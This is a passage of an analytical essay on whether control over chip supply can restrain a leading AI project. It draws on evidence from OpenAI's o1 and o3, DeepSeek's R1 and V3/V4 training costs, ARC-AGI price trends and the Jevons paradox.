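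But even in this forecast, the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year until the end of 2027, when it reaches about 10 gigawatts. The fast phase comes after years of buying from outsiders, and a supply cut in 2025 or 2026 would have left the company with far fewer machines when that phase began. Dean projects that 35% of the company's compute in 2027 will go to the AI researchers' experiments, several times what it takes to run the researchers themselves. With a fixed stock of chips, the million researchers would probably be limited by a lack of machines for experiments long before a lack of ideas.

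## OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the ability bought with compute at run time

For years before OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024, adding chips to run a finished model let a company serve more people but did little to improve each answer. o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Such *reasoning models* generally do better the longer they reason, so a developer can increase a model's ability after training by using more inference compute on each question.

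Using more compute at run time could strengthen physical leverage, because a project needs chips every time it wants a good answer to a hard question. But a large project can move chips from serving customers to a few hard questions, which could weaken that leverage. The effect depends largely on how much ability the extra compute adds and how long a given ability requires a lot of compute.

### How a model learns to reason

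Most leading developers disclose little about how they train reasoning models. The main exception is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The simplest model it describes is R1-Zero. DeepSeek took an ordinary pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and improved it by *reinforcement learning* alone: the model attempted problems, a program scored the attempts, and a training procedure made high-scoring behavior more likely. Each training step went like this:

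1. The training software picked 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, all with answers that a program can check.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, giving its reasoning first and its final answer afterwards. Some randomness in the choice of words made the 16 differ.
3. A program scored each answer. In mathematics it compared the final result with the known solution, and in programming it ran the code against a set of tests. Answers also earned a reward for marking off the reasoning in the required format, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.
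4. The software compared each answer's score r with the other scores for the same question, and calculated its *advantage*: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
5. The training procedure adjusted the model's internal numbers so that answers with a positive advantage became a little more likely and those with a negative advantage a little less. Two further terms in the formula kept the model from changing too much at once.

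If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The model therefore shifts toward what it did in the four right answers. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million answers.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. Its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor's. (Accounts from early 2025, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0%.) Its answers grew longer throughout training, from hundreds of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) to thousands. The model began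 to check its own work and to try a second approach when the first failed, although no one had shown it examples of either.

Part of the improvement came from letting the model write more. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. R1-Zero's final score therefore reflects both a better model and more inference compute per question.

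The method requires the model to get at least one of its 16 answers to a question right. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same score, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. A base model that solves a problem 15% of the time will get at least one right answer in 16 tries about 93% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a model that solves it once in a thousand tries. Epoch AI made the same point about R1, and judged that most of the difficulty lay in having a good, cheap and fast base model to start from. Developers get such models from pre-training, which takes far more compute than DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning.

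### Longer reasoning, more attempts and better selection

A developer who wants a better answer from a finished model can let it reason for longer. The model can then split a problem into steps, notice mistakes and start again. Each step depends on the ones before it, so they have to happen in sequence, and more chips do not speed them up much.

Another option is to run many attempts at once and take the most common answer. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5% and k at 64, that is 96%. But a vote would probably miss the right answer, since only about three of the 64 attempts would reach it and some wrong answer may well be more common.

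The developer therefore also needs a way to choose among the attempts. Sometimes a program can do this, for instance by running tests on computer code. Otherwise the developer can train a second model to score them, but that model will make mistakes.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the earlier model GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. The score for o1 rose to 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and to 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

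A programming result shows how much o1's performance can depend on selecting among its answers. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. It scored 213 points. It would have scored about 156 if OpenAI had picked the submissions at random from what the model wrote. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, and OpenAI needed no selection method because the competition's grader identified the best submissions. Few valuable problems outside mathematics and programming come with a grader that can do this.

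OpenAI also published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME. One plots it against the compute used for reinforcement learning, the other against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rises steadily in both, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Over the range of the charts the relation is roughly

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points, b. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results*, from the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, summarized it as a linear gain in accuracy for an exponential increase in compute. The line can't stay straight forever, if only because accuracy stops at 100%. The foundation's notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* say that gains typically flatten as a model thinks for longer.

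Under this pattern, a large gain in accuracy from inference alone requires enormous amounts of hardware, as the continuous view would predict. But the same curve implies that taking away half of a project's chips lowers its accuracy on any one question by only 0.3 × b points, where b is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in compute.

### o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People do well at these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two human testers scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles. Language models did badly for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

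In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's next reasoning model, usually called o3-preview, on 100 unpublished puzzles, using two settings at OpenAI's direction. The results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), but the costs are ARC Prize's revised figures from December 2025.

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Minutes per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
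|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 335,000 | 1.3 | 75.7% | $26 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 57 million | 13.8 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The high setting used about 172 times the compute and gained 11.8 points, or roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 12.5 points would have required another 230-fold increase and cost about a million dollars per puzzle, compared with the $5 or so per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

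The time column also matters for leverage. The high setting took only about ten times as long as the low one, evidently because OpenAI ran many of the attempts in parallel on more machines. With only the machines used for the low setting, the high one would have taken about four hours instead of 14 minutes. A shortage of chips therefore delays an answer but doesn't prevent it when the work consists of parallel attempts. A four-hour wait is long for a customer, but not for a laboratory with an important research problem.

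ARC Prize did not think compute explained o3-preview's scores, because spending more on GPT-4 could not have produced them, and it expected further progress to come from new ideas. That supports the sudden-takeover view, at least about where the breakthrough came from. A new idea made o3-preview possible, and compute then determined how well it scored.

It is unclear how general the ability was. OpenAI said it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the test's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it scored only 41% and 53% on the same test at its low and medium settings.

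### How fast the price fell

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize estimated its cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of a comparable product. The estimates changed a good deal, although the number of calculations stayed the same. ARC Prize first put the high setting at around $3,000 per puzzle, then in spring 2025 at possibly $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, and now puts it at $4,560. Developer Simon Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* recorded the original cost of running the low setting on 400 public puzzles as $6,677, and ARC Prize's page now lists $66,772 for the same run.

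Later models can be compared with o3-preview on the same test. A forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), covers two of Google's Gemini models for November 2025, though the cost of the stronger one is an assumption. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) provides a comparison for July 2026.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, low compute | 75.7% | $26 |
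| December 2024 | o3-preview, high compute | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The price of a score in the high eighties fell by a factor of about 228,000 in a little over 19 months, from the high setting of o3-preview to DeepSeek's model. The two-cent price for DeepSeek's model is rounded, so the actual factor could be anywhere from 180,000 to 300,000. The fall is equivalent to the price halving roughly every 33 days, or dropping 2,000-fold per year.

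The figure is real but misleading as a measure of hardware, partly because the high setting was an extremely wasteful way to get the last 12 points. If we measure from the low setting instead, the price fell 1,300-fold, or about 85-fold per year, while the score rose by 13 points.

Prices also include profit. ARC Prize's current estimate for o3-preview assumes $80 per million tokens. DeepSeek charges $0.27 per million output tokens for V4 Flash, according to Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, so two cents buys at most about 74,000 tokens. The 228,000-fold fall therefore combines a nearly 800-fold drop in tokens per puzzle with a drop of about 300-fold in the price per token. Smaller models and better chips explain some of the drop in token price, but some of it probably reflects a thinner profit margin. When Epoch AI compared o1 with R1, which cost about 30 times less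 and performed about as well, it attributed most of the price difference to OpenAI's markup.

The hardware needed for the high-setting result probably fell at least several hundredfold, provided that V4 Flash uses no more computation per token than o3-preview did. That seems a safe assumption, because V4 Flash uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Compared with the low setting, the saving in tokens was only about fivefold, so the reduction in hardware is much harder to estimate.

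The fall in price may also be partly specific to this test. Developers have had years to prepare their models for ARC puzzles, and in 2024 a combination of specialized, low-compute competition entries already scored 81%. But prices also fell on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor test. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, while V4 Flash scored 61.4% at $0.04, though on a different set of hidden puzzles.

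By November 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. They did so because the models were better, whereas o3-preview, on its curve of score against cost, would have needed several hundred thousand dollars per puzzle.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws it out

One explanation of R1-Zero's improvement is that reinforcement learning taught it to solve problems the base model could not. Another is that the base model could already solve most of the problems R1-Zero solves, but only occasionally, and the training made it do so reliably.

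The best-known evidence for the second explanation is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yue and colleagues. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. With one attempt, the trained models easily outperformed the base models. As k grew, the base models caught up, and with enough attempts they solved more problems than the trained ones. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had concentrated the models on solutions the base models could already find, and that the trained models had lost some of those solutions.

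Two replies appeared within months. Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and that this happens more often as the number of attempts grows. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning and a right answer, the trained models stayed ahead. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia ran the reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, on a small model and a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed however many times it tried.

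DeepSeek reached a conclusion close to that of Yue and colleagues. It wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute unlock it. It also said that the pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero had already learned from many examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

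The amount of feedback also suggests that training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, so the 5.3 million verdicts in R1-Zero's training add up to less than a megabyte. That seems too little to teach a model mathematics from nothing, but it could well be enough to teach it which parts of its existing knowledge to use. The replies show that longer training can go further, so training probably does both, with drawing out existing abilities accounting for most of the early gains that took little compute.

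The difference between drawing out ability and creating it matters less for leverage than it seems to. A model that needs one attempt where its predecessor needed 200 cuts inference compute by a factor of 200, and it also works on problems where nobody could have picked the right answer out of the 200. But if reinforcement learning mostly draws out ability, then pre-training limits the gains it can produce with little compute, and a project will need another large pre-training run once it has used them up. That would favor the continuous view. It would also mean that a model already in the data center may contain much more ability than anyone has yet drawn out, and that drawing it out takes few chips, which lends some support to the sudden-takeover view.

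### How the training scales

Reasoning training took little compute at first. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains over GPT-4o to a major algorithmic innovation rather than to a large increase in training compute. Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. The true figure is probably much lower, because Epoch AI had to guess how many answers the model wrote per training step, and its guess was 128 times the number DeepSeek later published. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* calls it remarkable that the method worked so well with so little compute. That result is some of the best evidence from this period for the present-methods version of the sudden view.

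Reasoning training could not remain a small part of total training compute for long. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes developers increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, the reasoning phases typically took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025, while the whole training of xAI's Grok 3 took more than 10²⁶. Two or three more tenfold increases would close that gap in six to fifteen months. After that, reasoning training can grow only as fast as the industry's largest runs, about fourfold a year. If R1's run was smaller than Epoch AI thought, there was somewhat more room, but with compute growing tenfold every three to five months, another factor of 100 lasts less than a year.

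Researchers led by a group at Meta measured the shape of the curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare training recipes, and proposed one that they called ScaleRL. They found that performance R follows an S-shaped curve in compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling on the score, C_mid is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Many details of a recipe changed only how quickly the score approached the ceiling, but others changed the ceiling itself. A recipe that looked best in a short run sometimes had a lower ceiling than the alternatives. Fitting the curve to the early part of a run made it possible to predict how a run of 100,000 chip-hours would turn out.

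That last result helps a project with a fixed stock of chips, because it can test recipes in short runs and save its hardware for the best one. But larger models had higher ceilings in these experiments, so a project that has reached its current model's ceiling needs either a better recipe or a bigger model, which takes more pre-training.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a more pessimistic account in two 2025 essays. He argued that a model can learn from every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single piece of feedback, so it learns far less per unit of compute. The problem gets worse, he argued, as tasks get longer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* he compared the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on the AIME from about 20% to about 80%. By his reading, the same gain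 would have needed a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

If Ord is right, a developer that has used up the early gains will get most of its further improvement from longer reasoning, which takes extra computation for every question. Ability would then depend much more on a continuing supply of chips and electricity. But his estimate is based on one model's charts and leaves out improvements in the training method. The fall in prices on ARC-AGI-1 suggests that those improvements have been large.

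### Many tasks, or a few important ones

With a fixed stock of chips, a project can run many copies of a model that reason briefly or fewer that reason at length. Running twice as many copies at the same depth of reasoning takes twice the chips. Plans that involve millions of artificial workers, like the one in Dean's forecast, therefore depend heavily on hardware, and a cut in chip supply limits them in direct proportion. This part of the evidence favors the continuous view.

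A project that loses compute has no reason to cut equally on every question. It can use as much compute as before on a small number of important tasks and less on the rest. After a year, the supply cut worked out earlier would leave a project with a third of the compute it had planned. If the project spread that cut evenly, its score would fall by 2.5 points at o3-preview's gain of about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. On the steeper part of the curve, where Ord's reading of o1 gives 30 points per tenfold increase, it would fall by 14 points.

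It can also take chips away from its customers. If half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were serving users at the end of 2025, then at $2 per chip-hour their time was worth about $1.7 million an hour. That would pay for nearly 400 problems an hour at the price of o3-preview's high setting, and more if the problems were priced at what they cost OpenAI to run. This favors the sudden-takeover view, because every company with a popular product already has the compute for a burst of very deep reasoning. The main limit is identifying which attempts succeeded. Thousands of attempts at a research problem are of little use if checking them requires experiments, because experiments in AI research also take chips.

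The falling price of a given ability also weakens leverage. V4 Flash is a 167-gigabyte download, so three H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it. Solving a puzzle costs two cents, which pays for 36 seconds on one chip at $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI proposal would allow outside monitored sites, could solve about 38,000 puzzles a day. In December 2024, reaching the same score cost thousands of dollars per puzzle and was possible only inside OpenAI. Outsiders who control the hardware can decide who gets a new ability first, but on this evidence they may have less than two years before almost anyone can run it.

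Those 19 months also count as warning, which fits the continuous view better. OpenAI first built an expensive, clumsy version of the ability and showed it in public, and the price then fell in stages that anyone could follow. Christiano's argument implies this order of events. But the warning depended on OpenAI choosing to show the expensive version, and a project that wanted to hide its progress could have kept that version secret.

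The cheap models also did not catch up on everything. In October 2026 an updated V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 4 points behind the leaders. On ARC-AGI-3, where the model has to explore an unfamiliar interactive environment and work out what to do, ARC Prize lists it at 5.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released a month later, at 100%. Some ARC-AGI-3 results use software that preserves a model's reasoning between steps, which may exaggerate the gap. Even so, the newest abilities appeared first at the companies with the most hardware, and those are the abilities that someone trying to restrain a leading project would care about.

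## DeepSeek-V3 and R1, strong models from a small training budget

DeepSeek made R1 by adding reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model it had released in December 2024. V3 did about as well as the leading American models of its kind, and DeepSeek put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. That figure covers a single training run by a company that owned far more chips than the run used, and how impressive it looks depends on which other model it is compared with. Many people nonetheless concluded that a strong model no longer needed many chips. If that were true, withholding chips would not restrain anyone with a few million dollars.

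### The final run

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 that calculates just as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Nvidia designed it to comply with American export rules.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
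| Training the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek stated that the total excludes its earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes the training of an early R1-type model, whose reasoning DeepSeek used to train V3.

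Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating the cost, but the published details allow a check. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token, so pre-training took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that compute comes to 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each chip, which Epoch AI estimates is 23% of the H800's maximum. A figure that low gives no reason for suspicion. Epoch AI was instead puzzled that the run had cost so much.

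Willison compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text and used 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek, yet V3 did better on most tests. The same formula gives Llama about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also 11 times V3's total. DeepSeek therefore saved chip time almost entirely by doing fewer operations rather than by running each chip more efficiently.

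Even so, V3's pre-training used three times the compute at which MIRI's proposed ban begins. On the sixteen H100s that the proposal would leave unmonitored, the whole run would have taken about 20 years.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

In a *dense* model such as Llama 3.1 405B, every token passes through every parameter. V3 is a *mixture of experts*. Most of its layers contain 256 alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, plus one block that every token uses. For each token, the layer works as follows:

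1. A small component called the router gives every expert a score, based on how well the token's internal representation matches a pattern the model has learned for that expert.
2. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight and the shared block process the token. The layer adds up their results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

V3 needed so few operations because it uses only 5.5% of its 671 billion parameters on any one token.

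Routers tend to favor a few experts, which leaves the chips holding the others idle. Developers usually correct this with a training penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score, lowering the number when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused. The adjustment affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their results get.

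The experts are also on different chips, so tokens have to move between them. Epoch AI estimated that without countermeasures, one part of this traffic would have taken 11 days, and all of it could have taken longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four eight-chip servers and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved.

*Multi-head latent attention* saves memory. When a language model writes, it refers back to all the earlier tokens, and it stores two sets of numbers for each token to avoid recalculating them. In a long text, these take up a lot of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method stores one compressed set per token and derives what the model needs from that. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the reduction at about 93% compared with standard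 attention. The method mostly makes a finished model cheaper to run. It probably also helped in training R1, since reinforcement learning consists largely of writing millions of long answers.

*8-bit arithmetic* stores numbers in half the usual 16 bits. This saves memory and, in theory, lets an H800 calculate twice as fast. But 8 bits can represent few distinct values. If one number in a large group is far bigger than the rest, scaling the group to fit it rounds the small ones to zero or close to it. To limit this, DeepSeek gave a separate scale to every 128 intermediate results and to every 128-by-128 block of parameters. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router, at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

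In practice the doubling in speed mostly disappeared. Meta's chips, working in 16 bits, each did about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, nearly the same as DeepSeek's. The traffic between experts seems to have offset the gain from the 8-bit format.

*Multi-token prediction* lets V3 learn more from each piece of text. During training, V3 predicts the next token and, through an extra module, the one after it. Training corrects the model for errors in both predictions. Afterward, DeepSeek can remove the module or keep it to generate text faster by guessing tokens in advance.

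Most of these ideas were not new. Google had used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and the French company Mistral released one in January 2024, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* points out. DeepSeek had introduced its attention method in an earlier model in May 2024. Its multi-token prediction built on work by others, including researchers at Meta. DeepSeek claimed to be the first to show that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model, but Patel and colleagues write that leading American laboratories had been doing 8-bit training for some time. This looks a lot like the process Hanson described, in which many modest insights accumulate across a large community.

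### The added cost of R1

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not disclose the cost of the reasoning training. A later version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, reports 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Of those hours, 101,000 went to training R1-Zero, 41,000 to a second round of training that produced R1, and 5,000 to preparing training examples. In total, DeepSeek used 512 chips for less than 12 days. The earlier outside estimate of about $1 million was more than three times the reported cost.

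On DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics, scoring 79.8% on the 2024 AIME against o1's 79.2%. It did worse on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, scoring 30.1% against o1's 47.0%. Patel and colleagues complained that DeepSeek had left out tests on which R1 did not lead, though o1 scored higher on 6 of the 11 tests that Epoch AI compared.

The $294,000 is on top of the cost of V3 and excludes trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips before committing to the full-size model. Those trials matter for leverage because, according to DeepSeek, their results gave it the confidence to scale up. In this case, a fairly small experiment predicted what would happen on a model more than 20 times larger, as one would expect on the sudden-takeover view.

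DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models made by Meta and Alibaba on 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. The models became much better at reasoning without any reinforcement learning. A project that can train on an existing model's answers can therefore skip most of the search for a method.

### Experiments, chips and staff

Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, argues in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that nobody should use the price of a final training run as the price of a model. His team tuned about 1,000 models to settle on a post-training recipe for one of its releases. He guessed, based on common industry practice and not on anything DeepSeek disclosed, that the pre-training experiments for V3 took two to four times the compute DeepSeek reported. If so, the experiments and the final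 run together cost $17 million to $28 million in chip time.

DeepSeek's test of its 8-bit training method shows how quickly the compute used for experiments adds up. The company trained models of two sizes in both 8-bit and 16-bit precision, using about a trillion tokens per run. The larger models were the size of its previous model, V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token. The two runs at that size would have taken about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 8% of V3's pre-training compute.

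Estimates of DeepSeek's whole operation are much larger and less certain. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that bought 10,000 A100s in 2021. Patel and colleagues believed that by January 2025 the two companies shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, and apparently many of the weaker H20s. The group estimated the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million.

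DeepSeek has not confirmed any of this. Lambert cited outside estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 chips, counted in A100s, which are slower than H100s. He estimated that DeepSeek cost around $500 million a year to run, based on the number of chips and the 139 technical authors on the V3 report, but stressed that he knew little about business costs in China.

Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek had left the compute figures out of the first R1 paper to hide the size of its fleet. The figures DeepSeek later published don't support that suspicion, at least for the successful runs. But a small final run doesn't rule out a large fleet. If DeepSeek had 20,000 H800s and H100s, V3's final run used only 1.6% of the chip time those GPUs could supply in a year.

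So repeating the training run would cost roughly $5.6 million for someone who already had DeepSeek's method. Someone who had to work out the method would need perhaps three to five times as much chip time, as well as an existing laboratory.

### How large a leap it was

A saving counts as a leap only if it is larger than normal progress would have produced. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold each year, a little faster than the threefold trend that Scher and colleagues use. They also report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it may fall as much as tenfold.

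V3 looks well ahead of the expected pace of efficiency gains when compared with Llama, a dense model, partly because Llama was an inefficient baseline. Epoch AI attributes much of V3's advantage to architectural improvements that Meta had not used, and notes that even the smaller Llama 3 70B took about twice V3's compute and performed clearly worse.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, is a better comparison because it was near the frontier when it came out and cheap for its ability. Patel and colleagues say only that it cost tens of millions of dollars to train. For two values in that range, the table shows how long the usual trend would have taken to produce V3's saving.

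| Baseline | Baseline's final run compared with V3's | Months between releases | Months needed at 4× a year | Months needed at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11× the chip-hours | 5 | 21 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $50 million | 9× the cost | 6 | 19 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $20 million | 3.6× the cost | 6 | 11 | 7 |

Compared with Llama, V3 represented about 21 months of progress in five months. Taking Sonnet's cost as $20 million, V3 was five months ahead of the slower trend and nearly in line with the faster one when compared with Sonnet.

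Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 lay close to the existing cost curve. The American models it matched were most of a year old by then, counting from their training instead of their release, and he considered V3 somewhat weaker than Sonnet. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 90.2% against Sonnet's 78.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but 42.0% against 50.8% on fixing faults in real software. Amodei runs a competitor and supports restricting China's chip supply, so he had reasons to play down the result. But he also knew what Sonnet had cost, which outsiders did not.

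His argument is probably closer to the truth than the headlines were. V3 was unusually efficient for a model with published methods, and if Sonnet was cheap to train, V3 was a few months ahead of the trend. If Sonnet cost $50 million, the saving is harder to attribute to the trend. In either case, V3 was well short of the sudden advance that would let one project pull away from everyone else.

### The market's reaction

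Nvidia's share price fell about 17% on January 27, 2025, a week after R1's release. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The DeepSeek scare caused losses of $1 trillion across global markets, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

Investors apparently reasoned that if AI needed less compute, AI companies would buy fewer chips. But efficiency also makes a product cheaper, so people use more of it, and the extra use can outweigh the saving. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

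Whether it does depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose algorithms improve so that each chip does k times as much useful work, and the price of AI falls by the same factor. If the amount of AI work that customers want then rises by a factor of k^ε, the number of chips they need changes by

k^ε / k = k^(ε − 1).

With a tenfold improvement and ε at 1.3, customers want 20 times as much AI work and need twice as many chips. If ε is 0.7, they want five times as much work and need half as many chips.

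Patel and colleagues thought the first case was closer to reality, although they considered the Jevons argument overhyped. They reported that rental prices for H100s and H200s were already rising in January 2025. Amodei described a second mechanism that doesn't involve customers. He argued that more capable models are so valuable that AI companies put any savings straight into training bigger ones.

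Later spending fits their view better than the market's. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft raised their capital spending by about two-thirds in 2025, so cheap training didn't halt the build-out. But they might have done so without DeepSeek, so the increase doesn't show that efficiency caused it.

The Jevons argument, that better algorithms lead companies to buy more chips, only holds when companies are free to buy them. It therefore doesn't apply to a project under a supply cut, which can only use better algorithms to get more from the chips it already has. A tenfold improvement then makes up for the loss of nine chips in every ten, provided the project can find the improvement with its remaining hardware.

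### DeepSeek's models in 2026

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, 16 months after V3. Its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives enough detail to estimate the models' pre-training compute in the same way.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
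| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Flash used about a quarter less training compute than V3, yet before post-training it beat V3's updated successor, V3.2, on most of DeepSeek's internal tests. V4-Pro used three times as much compute as V3, which is still less than half of what 2023's GPT-4 used and under a tenth of what Grok 3 used.

DeepSeek wrote that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the best models by about three to six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, put the lag at about eight months in its evaluation of V4-Pro. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI found that the model did about as well as GPT-5, whereas DeepSeek had compared it with newer models. CAISI believed the gap between American and Chinese models was widening, but The Decoder pointed to an independent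 index on which the gap had stayed about the same.

In January 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind. The later estimates are both higher and lower, so DeepSeek seems to have neither caught up nor fallen much further behind. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, in Homeland Security News Wire, includes the views of three analysts. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, took V4 as a sign that the American lead was holding, and thought it might grow as American companies used AI to speed up their own research.

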